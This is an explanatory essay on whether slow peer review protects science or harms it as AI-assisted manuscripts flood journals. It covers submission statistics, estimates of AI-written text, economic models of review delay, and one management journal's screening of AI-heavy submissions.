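# Slow peer review and AI-generated research: safeguard or liability?

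## How research is checked and how fast submissions are growing

In peer review, or refereeing, outside experts (usually unpaid) assess a research paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Acceptance serves as public certification that the paper's results have passed expert review. Employers, funders, doctors and journalists rely on this certification because they mostly cannot check the work themselves. Review takes months, and at some journals more than a year.

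Writing a paper no longer takes nearly that long. Raphael Wimmer, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, took 54 seconds to write up a made-up experiment with Prism, a writing tool from OpenAI. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post, quotes a news report in which Wimmer said that "clogging the scientific publishing pipeline has never been easier." A researcher with real results needs longer, perhaps some hours, but the manuscript then joins the same queue and waits months for a verdict. Do those months keep bad results out, hold good results back, or do neither?

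### From draft to certified paper

A biologist who drafts a paper with AI in an afternoon can submit it at once as a preprint, a public version that no referee has yet approved. Moderators at preprint servers such as arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and bioRxiv (biology) check that a submission is on topic and scholarly in form, but not whether it is correct. They usually finish within days. Richard She's *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), a bioRxiv preprint, carries a notice that it "was not certified by peer review."

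The biologist also sends the paper to a journal, where an editor reads it first and may reject it without consulting anyone else. This is called desk rejection, and it has become more common. On ScholarOne, a platform that many journals use to handle manuscripts, editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, according to *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) by Josh Dahl, the platform's general manager. At six journals of Britain's Royal Society, the median first response time, measured from submission to the journal's first decision, ranged from 12 to 33 days in 2025, according to the Royal Society's *Publishing times*. Those medians include both desk decisions and decisions that involved referees, so a paper that goes out to referees probably waits longer.

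If the editor thinks a manuscript is promising, it goes to referees, commonly two or three. They write reports, the authors revise and sometimes run new experiments, the referees may read the manuscript again, and the editor decides. In mathematics, a computer can do part of the checking through formal verification, in which a program such as Lean verifies each step of a proof. At the Royal Society's journals, the median time from submission to online publication was 140 to 258 days, of which 32 to 70 came after the final decision. That leaves very roughly 100 to 190 days for reviewing and revising. Cell biology can be slower. The blog post *Hold On Hope* puts the median at *Nature Cell Biology* above a year for the last five years, with several other journals in the field near or below 200 days, and most of the wait coming before acceptance.

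Besides checking, this time includes the time authors spend redoing experiments and the time a manuscript sits unread in a referee's inbox. The medians exclude any months a paper spent at journals that rejected it, because they count only time at the journal that published it.

Long waits for acceptance predate AI. Daniel Himmelstein of the University of California, San Francisco, analysed the dates on papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and found that the median time from submission to acceptance had stayed at about 100 days for 30 years. Physics Today's *How long does it take to publish a research paper* (2016) reported this result but noted that some journals had become slower. Over about a decade, the wait rose from 85 days to 150 at *Nature* and from 37 to 125 at *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal.

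Checks after publication have no set timetable. Other researchers may attempt a replication, repeating the study with new data to see whether the result holds. Rerunning the original code on the original data is called reproduction and is a weaker test. If someone finds a serious fault, the journal may retract the paper, which means formally withdrawing it. Nobody has a duty to start a replication or a retraction, both can take years, and most papers never go through either.

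### Three different delays

Arguments about slow science often conflate the time until a result is public, the time until it is certified, and the time until somebody corrects an error in it. Preprints have cut the first delay to days, at least in fields where researchers post them. In those fields, slow refereeing mainly delays certification. Colleagues can read, test and build on a correct and important result while the referees deliberate, but the researcher still lacks the certification that counts for jobs and grants, and outsiders lack a reason to trust the claim. A wrong result is just as public during review. In fields where preprints are not customary, publication and certification still happen together, so a slow referee delays both.

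Correction starts only after the checks have failed, and fabricated references give a recent measure of how often that happens. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that about one in 277 papers that PubMed indexed in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The team also found that the rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. A referee could catch such an error by looking up the title, but these papers were published anyway, and the false references stay in the literature until a journal corrects them.

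### How fast submissions are growing

Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, received 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%, according to economist Peter Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Its submissions grew again, by over 20%, in the first half of 2026, according to its parent company RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). Springer Nature's submissions rose faster in 2025, by more than 30% to 3.1 million, and it published 539,000 research articles, according to its press release *Springer Nature's 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026).

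Published output has grown far more slowly than submissions. Elsevier published 10% more articles in the first half of 2025, according to RELX's *First half results 2025 transcript* (2025), and 7% more in the first half of 2026. Springer Nature's output rose by about 13% in the first half of 2026, in a market that the company estimates grew by 8%, according to *Strong H1 performance led by momentum in Research* (2026). Many of the extra submissions are therefore rejected. But a manuscript that three journals reject and a fourth accepts counts as four submissions, so part of the growth may come from repeat submissions of the same papers.

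On ScholarOne, submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% above the year before, when growth had been 17%. Submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals, which receive fewer than 15 manuscripts a quarter, and 20% at those receiving more than 1,500. Dahl cautions that this pattern could mean either that authors are aiming low-effort, AI-assisted papers at the journals least able to screen them or that researchers in expanding fields are looking for new outlets. In *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025*, Cyberpsychology's editors report that the journal received more submissions but no more good ones.

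Computer science, which publishes largely through conferences with fixed deadlines, has had the sharpest jumps. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). According to Jessica Hullman's blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, the latest submission cycle of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) drew over 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the cycle before, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) now receives 500 submissions in 19 days, down from about 60. These venues serve a field that is growing quickly, so they are a poor guide to submission growth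 in physics or history. ArXiv, which spans many fields, grew more slowly, by 14.3% in 2025.

Some of this growth would have happened without AI. Achim cites an estimate that scientific publication grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, says Elsevier's submissions historically grew in the "high single digits." He attributes the current rate to more researchers, more research spending and better productivity tools, and perhaps to authors moving towards established brands as worries about research integrity spread. He expects growth to settle in the low double digits. On those figures, roughly a third to a half of Elsevier's recent growth is the old trend continuing. The difference still matters over time, since submissions double in about nine years at 8% a year and in under four at 20%.

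It is harder to say how much of the excess is due to AI. Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues found that total submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while submissions with little or no AI-written text declined. *Flooded Zones Part 1* also quotes this result. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI drove the increase, but the shift toward AI-written text does not prove this by itself, because authors who would have submitted anyway may simply have started drafting with AI. Kusumegi and colleagues, whom Achim cites, provide better evidence. They estimate that researchers who adopt AI go on to produce between 24% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Faster writing does not by itself reduce the time experts need to check whether each manuscript's claims are correct.

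### How much of the literature AI has helped write

Research is AI-assisted if a human author used AI for part of it, and AI-generated if it comes mostly or wholly from AI. This distinction explains why published estimates of AI use differ so widely. In the fields that researchers have measured most closely, the majority of recent papers show signs of AI assistance, but far fewer contain passages that AI seems to have written outright.

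The highest figure comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who studied 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, overuse certain words. The researchers took 379 of them, fitted the trend in each word's use from 2018 to 2022, and extended it to predict how many papers would contain the word if nobody used AI. Let *p* be that predicted share and *q* the share they actually observed. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the assisted share would have to be at least

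(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a predicted 33%, which implies that AI was used on at least 25% of them. Combining many words brings this lower bound close enough to the true share to serve as an estimate. For full papers, the estimate was 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025 alone. Earlier studies put the 2024 share at 12–16%, but they reported only the difference between observed and predicted word frequencies, which is always too low. The 2025 estimate was 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom.

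All such estimates share a weakness, which Saad and Ting (2026) acknowledge in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*. Nobody can observe how often scientists would write "pivotal" today if ChatGPT had never existed. Some people pick up the vocabulary from reading AI text, and others drop a word once it becomes a known giveaway. Saad and Ting therefore ran their model of 207,111 astronomy papers under three assumptions about that missing baseline. Their main estimate for 2025 is 54%, with a statistical margin of eight points either way, and the choice of baseline could add up to 26 points more. When they varied their other assumptions as well, the figure never dropped below 36%. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed any AI use, and because nearly all of those disclosures described help with grammar, clarity or language editing, a large assisted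 share doesn't measure how many papers are wrong.

Detectors that judge whole passages give much lower numbers. Richard She used one, Pangram, to check papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals and found an AI-written passage in 12.4% of those published in 2025. Six papers out of 5,077 appeared to be fully AI-generated. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. The figure is far below 89% mainly because the two methods detect different things. Word counts pick up light editing anywhere in a paper, whereas Pangram detects machine-written stretches of several hundred words. This analysis also left out the methods sections and included *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where such passages were very rare. In addition, papers published in 2025 were often written a year or more earlier.

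Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers but no more than 9% of mathematics papers. More recent data suggest wider use in mathematics. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that a detector built for mathematical text flagged 17.6% of the proofs in a sample of arXiv papers from August 2026, compared with 0.008% of proofs from years before ChatGPT. A human may still have devised the argument in a flagged proof and used AI only to word it.

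### The case for slowness and the case against it

Defenders of slow review argue that the wait discourages weak submissions. In a 2013 model by Cotton, which Achim cites, editorial delays and submission fees encourage authors to hold back papers they think a journal will reject, which saves referees' time. Dahl argues that effort also acts as an ethical check, because hiring a paper mill (a business that produces papers in bulk and sells authorship of them) takes deliberate steps that most people recognise as wrong, while drafting with AI takes hardly any.

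Critics reply that slow review delays good papers too, and most hurts people with the least time to spare. In *Editorial limbo*, Pacheco Torgal (2026) says delay limits the speed and fairness of science and directly affects the funding, careers and mental health of early-career researchers. Heesen and Bright, quoted by a commenter on Hullman's post, would abolish review before publication.

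## Delay as a deterrent to weak papers and a cost to good ones

Much of the research on whether slow review is useful comes from economics, whose journals are among the slowest. When Ofer Azar of Ben-Gurion University studied the question in *The Review Process in Economics* (2005), authors commonly waited three to six months for a first decision, although a referee needs roughly three to six hours to read a paper and write a report. Azar quotes the economist Franklin Fisher, who said a referee is late with a paper "because it is sitting in a pile on his or her desk." Azar agrees that this idle time does not improve the review, but argues that journals may still be too fast.

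### Waiting as the price of submitting

In the early 2000s an author could send a finished paper to a leading economics journal for a fee of around $50 and half an hour of printing and posting. Reviewing it then took about eleven hours of expert time, five for each of two referees and one for the editor. Azar values that time, with overheads, at $600. Because authors bear so little of this cost, they have reason to try journals that will almost certainly reject them. The wait deters them. Journals insist on considering a paper exclusively, so each rejection delays submission to the next journal, and any reward for publication, by four months.

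Azar estimates the size of this deterrent from studies of professors' pay. An article in one of the ten best journals raises an economist's salary by about 3%, and one in the next tier (ranked roughly 11th to 55th) raises it by 1.7%. On a salary of $90,000, over 30 years and with future income discounted at 6% a year, the article in the better journal is worth about $16,000 more. A four-month wait costs the author a third of one year's raise, or between $510 and $900, which is at least six times the fee and postage combined. Dividing the total cost of an attempt by $16,000 gives 4.5%, the lowest chance of acceptance at which a top journal is worth trying.

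That cut-off falls to 2.3% if the journal answers in two months and to 0.5% if it answers in about a day, and it rises to 7.1% if the journal takes six months. Azar assumes that papers between 2.3% and 4.5% are at least as common as papers just above 4.5%. On that assumption, halving the wait would bring each of the top five journals about 629 more submissions a year, on top of the roughly 630 it was already receiving. Referees would read and reject nearly all of the additional papers. Handling 8,000 extra submissions across the whole profession's journals would cost as much as employing 40 professors.

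Faster decisions might not get papers published sooner, because more submissions for the same number of places mean more rejections per paper. In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) considers a chain of five journal tiers. A paper that is rejected every time is submitted 1.94 times on average if its author gives up half the time after each rejection, and five times if the author never gives up. Quick rejections send such a paper to the next journal's referees sooner.

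Azar (2007), in *The slowdown in first-response times of economics journals*, argues that the ideal wait for a first response lengthened as actual waits rose from one to two months around 1960 to three to six months by the early 2000s. Papers had become longer and more mathematical, so each wasted review took more hours. Economists had also begun to post working papers (their name for preprints) online, so slow journals delayed the spread of results less. Working papers made up under 3% of the citations in two leading journals in 1960 and about 14% in 2002. At most, this shows that the wait moved in the right direction, not that six months is better than three.

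The weak point is the number of extra submissions, which Azar calculated but did not observe. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, assume instead that publishing in a top journal is so rewarding that long refereeing deters "almost no submissions," but they do not test this either. Journals' own records from before and after a change in review speed could settle the question, but neither side had them. Azar notes that finance and accounting journals answered in one to two months and generally charged authors more, up to $450 at one journal. If that arrangement kept weak papers away, journals can deter them without being slow.

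### When papers cost almost nothing to prepare

Azar's author already has a finished paper. AI changes the cost of getting that far, and of rewriting a paper to suit a more demanding journal. A rule in a footnote to Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, makes it possible to compare that cost with the cost of delay. (Their full model, which deals with overloaded referees, comes later.) They imagine two journals, a selective one and a very large one that accepts everything else. The author's choice depends on five quantities:

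- *v_e* is what publication in the selective journal is worth to the author.
- *v_m* is what publication in the large journal is worth.
- *a* is the chance that the selective journal accepts the paper.
- *γ* is the extra cost of preparing the paper for the selective journal.
- *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a publication's value that is left after the wait for a rejection.

An author who goes straight to the large journal gets *v_m*. An author who tries the selective journal first pays *γ*, then gets *v_e* with probability *a*, or the delayed consolation *δ·v_m* with probability 1 − *a*. Trying the selective journal first is at least as good when

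*v_e·a* − *γ* + (1 − *a*)·*δ·v_m* ≥ *v_m*,

which rearranges to

(*v_e* − *δ·v_m*)·*a* ≥ *γ* + (1 − *δ*)·*v_m*.

The right-hand side is the price of an attempt. Its first term is the author's work and its second is the loss from waiting.

Suppose the selective journal is worth 10 and the large one 4. If preparing the paper costs 1 and waiting destroys a tenth of a publication's value (*δ* = 0.90), the price of an attempt is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The bracket on the left is 10 − 3.6 = 6.4. The lowest acceptance chance worth trying is therefore 1.4 / 6.4, or 21.9%. The same sum for a faster journal, and for a paper that costs nothing extra to prepare, gives these thresholds:

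| Extra cost of preparing the paper | Slow decision (*δ* = 0.90) | Fast decision (*δ* = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1 | 21.9% | 17.8% |
| *γ* = 0 | 6.3% | 1.3% |

Easy preparation weakens the deterrent far more than a fast decision does. Speeding up the journal lowers the threshold by about a fifth in the first row and by about four-fifths in the second, where preparation takes no effort and delay is the only deterrent. An editor who could safely have shortened the wait before AI might therefore regret doing so now. It would also be hard to make up the difference by slowing down. With *γ* = 0, getting back to a threshold of 21.9% requires *δ* to fall to 0.58. If 0.90 stood for a four-month wait, that would mean a wait of about 21 months.

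The values of 10 and 4 are arbitrary, and a researcher who has to run an experiment still needs most of the time and money it took before. The rule also covers only one paper at a time, which matters more for AI-generated work because delay doesn't limit how many papers an author can submit. An author with one paper a year who waits four months for a rejection loses a good part of the year. An author who produces ten papers a month waits just as long for each, but the waits overlap, and after the first few months decisions arrive as fast as the author submits papers.

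Quick responses from journals are another reason the deterrent has already shrunk in much of the natural sciences. The Royal Society's journals, for example, typically send a first response within about a month, partly because editors reject many papers at the desk. By Azar's arithmetic, a one-month wait and the $50 fee give a cut-off of just 1.3%. Quick desk rejection reduces the harm from hopeless submissions by sparing referees, but editors still have to read them, and authors lose almost nothing by submitting them.

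### Who minds waiting

The two columns of the table could also describe two authors submitting to the same journal. At Azar's discount rate of 6% a year, a four-month wait leaves *δ* at about 0.98. For *δ* to fall to 0.90 in that time, the paper has to lose value to its author at 27% a year. A professor with a permanent post is probably near 0.98. A researcher whose contract ends next summer could be at 0.90 or well below it, since a paper accepted in the autumn may come too late for a hiring committee that met in June.

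With *γ* = 0, the professor submits a paper with a 2% chance, while the researcher holds back one with a 5% chance, so delay has kept out the better paper. Fourie similarly argues that any price on submission selects the papers whose authors most value the attempt, and that this favors the best papers only if those authors tend to write them.

Paper mills probably mind waiting least. A mill with hundreds of papers under review receives a steady stream of decisions however long each one takes, and it can sell authorship on the papers that are accepted. It has some reason to avoid the slowest journals, because some customers need a publication by a certain date for a promotion. But its *δ* is near 1 and, with AI, its *γ* is near 0, which puts it in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

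In *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, the economist Christopher Cotton (2013) shares Azar's premise but finds that when authors differ in their ability or willingness to pay and to wait, journal quality is highest with moderate fees and moderate delays. The intuition is that a high fee alone loses good papers from authors without money and a long delay alone loses them from authors without time, while some of each keeps both losses small. The result doesn't specify how long a moderate delay is, so an editor cannot use it to judge whether four months is too long, but it does count against relying on delay alone. In an earlier paper, *An Application Game with Fees and Time Costs*, Cotton (2008) concludes more bluntly that a journal that uses delays instead of higher fees favours tenured authors (those with permanent posts) at the expense of untenured authors and of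 its own quality.

Azar doubts that untenured researchers would gain from faster journals. The top journals print the same number of articles however fast they work, so junior authors as a group could publish more there only if senior authors published less. Universities would then expect more articles for tenure. Faster journals would also draw more submissions, and editors would ask junior researchers, who have the most to lose by refusing, to referee them.

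This reasoning wrongly assumes that junior economists compete only with each other and that the delay affects them all equally. Hadavand and colleagues note that university administrators compare economists with candidates from other disciplines, where journals are quicker. The delay also varies widely among economists. Among articles that leading economics journals published in 2020, the fastest tenth were accepted within 10 months of submission, while the slowest tenth took 50 months or more. Two candidates with equally good papers can therefore reach a tenure decision with very different records, only because one candidate's papers took longer to be accepted.

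Authors also seem to tolerate delay more at prestigious journals. Information Matters' *Why slow journal decisions hurt more than we think* (2026) reports that authors give slow journals lower ratings, but that the effect is smaller for top-tier journals. Authors who give a journal a low rating may still submit to it. But if they are more tolerant of delay at prestigious journals, delay deters submissions least at the journals that attract the most long-shot papers.

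### A backlog that nobody chose

A journal that used delay to deter weak papers would set its length on purpose and stop imposing it once a paper had shown promise. Azar says the time it takes to judge a revised paper "should be as short as possible," because the editor already wants that paper and there is nothing left to deter. In a companion paper, *The Academic Review Process*, Azar even suggests making low-quality papers wait longer than good ones. That requires an editor to sort the papers first, which doesn't happen when they are just waiting in a referee's backlog.

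The economist Glenn Ellison documented how publication delays in economics grew from about 1970 to 2000. In Azar's summary, the main cause was that journals came to require more rounds of revision, and more extensive ones. By 1999 the average paper in the five leading journals took 21.9 months from submission to acceptance, and about 31 months to appear in print. The wait for a first response, the only part that Azar defends, accounted for four of those 31 months. If the paper had already been rejected by two other journals, first responses took up 12 months of a total of 39. Even if Azar is entirely right about deterrence, the argument does not justify most of the delay.

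Hadavand and colleagues brought the measurements up to date and compared economics with other fields. The working-paper version of their study, *Publishing Economics* (2021), includes these times from submission to acceptance:

| Journals | Mean, 2012–13 (months) | Mean, 2020 (months) | Slowest tenth in 2020 took at least (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading economics journals | 24.7 | 26.4 | 50 |
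| Three leading journals in political science and psychology | 12.8 | 14.4 | 24 |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* | 5.8 | 7.2 | 13 |

An economics paper that took the median time in 2020 would have been slower than 97% of the papers in the science journals *Nature* and *PNAS*. Part of the difference may be because those journals publish shorter papers and appear far more often.

Three of the economics journals also let the researchers follow 241 articles through every round. Authors caused much of the delay. Papers of middling speed spent about 10 months with the journal and 10 with their authors, while the slowest tenth spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with their authors. Nobody seems to have planned these delays, and at least one editor had not noticed them. That editor objected to the request for old data, saying the journal was no longer slow. Its average had improved slightly, but it had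 more very slow papers than before.

An unplanned backlog can still deter weak papers, and it conveniently grows when submissions do. But the wait also grows for strong papers, and it continues through revisions, when deterrence no longer serves a purpose.

### Whether slow review makes papers better

Slow review could also be justified if it improved the papers that get through. Hadavand and colleagues tested this by counting citations to the 241 articles for eight or nine years after publication. Articles that went through a third or fourth round were cited somewhat more than those accepted after two, though the statistical evidence is weak. For a given number of rounds, extra months at the journal made no difference to citations once the researchers compared papers within the same journal. Extra months with the authors were associated with fewer citations.

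The working paper described additional rounds as "productive." The 2022 version reports only a relationship, which is safer because papers were not randomly assigned to fast or slow review, and the slow ones may have had more problems to begin with. Citations also measure attention, and an influential paper can be wrong. Because the sample contains only published articles, it cannot show how many weak papers the wait deterred. The study therefore does not weaken Azar's argument, but it does undermine the idea that a paper improves while it sits in a queue. If anything helps, it is the exchange between referees and authors.

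Since 2007, *Economic Inquiry*, a mid-ranking journal, has let authors skip most of that exchange by choosing a fast track, on which the editor either accepts the paper as it stands or rejects it. Hadavand and colleagues found that the journal accepted 15.9% of fast-track papers and 14.9% of the others, and that the fast-track papers were later cited more. Ninety percent of accepted papers took 7.5 months or less on the fast track, compared with 17 months or less on the ordinary one. More successful and more senior authors were more likely to choose the fast track, which could explain the difference in citations. Authors five to ten years past their doctorate, the group most likely to be facing a tenure decision, were also more likely to choose it.

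One piece of evidence suggests that good refereeing takes time. Daniel Hamermesh found in 1994 that heavily cited economists took about three weeks longer than the average referee to return a report. If their reports are better, which Hamermesh assumed but did not test, the extra three weeks may be worthwhile, but they would not account for a four-month wait.

### What the wait costs correct results

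A correct paper gains nothing from the deterrent effect of delay and still has to wait for certification. Hadavand and colleagues think posting it as a working paper in the meantime helps less than it seems to, partly because there are so many working papers that even specialists struggle to find the important ones. AI makes good papers even harder to find by adding weak preprints. Azar mentions that some economists avoid writing about current policy at all because the debate will be over by the time a journal publishes their work.

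The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of how much people risk by using results before referees have approved them, because doctors and governments had to act on preprints. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley and colleagues, 2022) compared preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv, its medical counterpart, with the versions that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, but most of those changes did not alter the main message. *Consistency of covid-19 trial preprints with published reports and impact for decision making* (Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2022) found few important differences between the preprint and journal versions of trials of COVID-19 treatments.

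This evidence suggests that readers of those preprints lost little by not waiting. But both comparisons include only preprints that a journal later published, so they leave out those so flawed that every journal rejected them, which are the ones referees exist to stop. Brierley and colleagues' sample is even narrower because it covers papers that passed review within the first months of the pandemic. An unchanged conclusion may also be wrong, because the referees may have missed the same mistake as the authors. The studies support treating a preprint from a competent group as a fair guide to the eventual article, but they provide little evidence about an unfamiliar preprint that AI may have generated.

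### Results that expire in the queue

In research on AI itself, unlike in most fields, the subject may be out of date before anyone reads the paper. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated large language models between 2023 and 2026. For each, Gabashvili checked whether the developer of the newest model tested had since released a successor. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release.

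The journals are mostly not to blame for this. Among the journal articles that appeared too late and had usable dates, 80.6% were already late when the journal received them, so instant refereeing would have let fewer than one in five appear in time. The time before submission went on designing, running and writing up the study, and in some cases on earlier submissions to other journals, which are a cost of slow review that receipt dates don't capture. The models in preprints were on average 109 days younger at posting than those in journal submissions were at receipt, though the two groups contain different studies and perhaps different kinds of author.

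In medicine, the delay can come from rigour as well as from queues. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), randomised controlled trials tested models about 14 months older than those in the study's reference group, while preprints tested models about three months newer. The comparison covers only papers that name a model in the title or abstract, which about a third of preprints do. Trials must recruit and follow patients, so the strongest evidence about medical AI will tend to concern the oldest systems, however quickly referees work.

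Many researchers also test models that are already behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper trailed by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most papers. In the 746 that stated it, the gap was 3.52 points. In both cases, the gap existed before any journal was involved, and the wait for publication added to it.

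The results of a careful test of a 2024 model remain true of that model even when it is out of date. They become misleading when readers take them as a statement about AI today. Authors encourage this reading by generalizing, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole. A referee could correct such a conclusion in a minute, which would help readers more than shortening the review by a month.

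Governments face the same timing problem with higher stakes. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on early evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for firm evidence, a serious risk may arrive before they are prepared. Policymakers who insist on peer-reviewed studies are choosing to wait, and in AI they will often have to make decisions about current systems using evidence about earlier ones.

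How much delay matters depends on what a study found. If it shows that a model can help an amateur do something dangerous, the warning stays relevant during review and after the model is retired, because newer models will usually have at least the same ability. If it shows that a model *cannot* do this, the reassurance may be out of date once the next model is released, even if a journal accepts the paper six months later. The warning may still be wrong, and a government about to restrict a technology has good reason to want it checked, but it can begin preparing during the review. It should treat the reassurance as dated even after referees have approved it.

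## How cheap papers overload editors and referees

When waiting and preparation no longer deter authors, journals have to do more of the sorting themselves. Even for a routine referee's report, an expert needs several hours to check whether a paper's claims are correct. Editors cannot spend that long on every manuscript, so they decide which ones to send to referees based on things they can see in a few minutes, such as fluent prose, a thorough-looking analysis, a respected source of data or a well-known university.

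These features were useful because they took effort or skill, and authors who could supply them were more likely to have done the research well, though no such feature makes a result correct. Economists call this kind of feature a costly signal. It separates strong work from weak only while weak authors find it harder to produce than strong authors do, and AI now produces fluent prose and tidy analyses for anyone.

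### Polished prose as a sign of quality

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that researchers produce 24% to 89% more manuscripts after adopting AI. They analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN) between January 2018 and June 2024. To identify adopters, they trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and GPT-3.5 rewrites of them, and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract it flagged. They then compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after that date, excluding core AI research because it was growing quickly anyway.

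Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names working in Asia (43% to 89%, depending on the archive) and smallest for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%), as we would expect if AI mainly saves people the work of writing in a second language. Some of the extra papers are presumably good ones previously held back by language barriers.

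Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. An author's adoption date is always a month in which the author posted a paper, and authors who post more papers have more chances to cross the threshold. An author who was about to become more productive for another reason, such as a new laboratory, could therefore appear to have been sped up by AI. The data also end in mid-2024, before much more capable models arrived, so the figures may be too low for today.

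Their second finding matters more to editors. They scored the complexity of each text with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. They found the same reversal when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

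Publication by June 2024 is a crude test of quality, since a preprint posted that spring had hardly any time to get through review. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month of posting. They also repeated the analysis using referees' scores instead of publication, on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and found the same reversal.

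Some referees may have recognised ChatGPT's style and marked papers down for it, in which case the reversal partly reflects dislike of the style rather than weakness in the research. Either way, editors can no longer treat a sophisticated abstract as a sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues expect them to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would undo much of the help AI gives outsiders.

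### What reached the editors of one journal

Preprint archives do not show which papers journals reject. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had access to this information for *Organization Science* because all four of them edit the journal. Their paper, *More Versus Better*, examines 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 referees' reports from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored each abstract for AI writing with Pangram, the detector that She used on biomedical papers. In a check of 230 full manuscripts, papers whose abstracts scored high generally scored high throughout, though individual papers varied a good deal.

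Gartenberg and colleagues calculated the 42% rise in submissions by comparing January 2022 to November 2023 with January 2024 to November 2025. They label the earlier period "before ChatGPT," but it includes ChatGPT's first year. If AI was already adding submissions in 2023, the figure understates the rise from pre-ChatGPT levels. For comparison, the COVID-19 pandemic brought a temporary rise of 20%. By February 2026, most submitted abstracts showed some AI writing.

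Editors treated these papers very differently depending on the score:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT's release | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did authors no harm, but heavy use went with many more desk rejections and far fewer invitations to revise. The gap in the last column is a little too large, because 46 of the 473 papers with the highest scores have no recorded outcome and were probably still under review. Among papers that went to referees and have a recorded outcome, editors invited revisions of 15% of those with the highest scores and 23% of those with the lowest. The difference in desk rejections was much wider. So at this journal, a quick look by an editor kept out most of the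 heavily AI-written papers, and months of refereeing added comparatively little.

This does not show that AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, a high AI score no longer predicted rejection, so high scores may simply be more common among authors whose papers are weaker anyway. They think editors seldom recognised AI text but did not test this, and editors who did recognise it may have rejected papers partly for that reason. Editors and referees face the same workload whichever explanation is right.

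The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average Flesch score was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Gartenberg and colleagues count this as a decline in writing quality, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose was associated with success in papers written without AI. At *Organization Science*, papers with easier prose were desk-rejected slightly less often. An editor could not safely use either result as a general rule for screening papers.

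Many business schools reward publication in a list of 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005, and *Organization Science* is on it. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools whose output in those journals had risen most after the list appeared and matched each to a school with a similar earlier record. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the 48 schools rose more than those from their matches, by about one extra paper per school every ten months. Nearly all of the difference came from papers with AI-written text, and submissions with little or no AI did not fall to offset it. This is better evidence that AI added papers than the journal's overall trend is, although faster growth in research staff at the 48 schools could have had a similar effect. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference shrinks by a third and is statistically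 weak.

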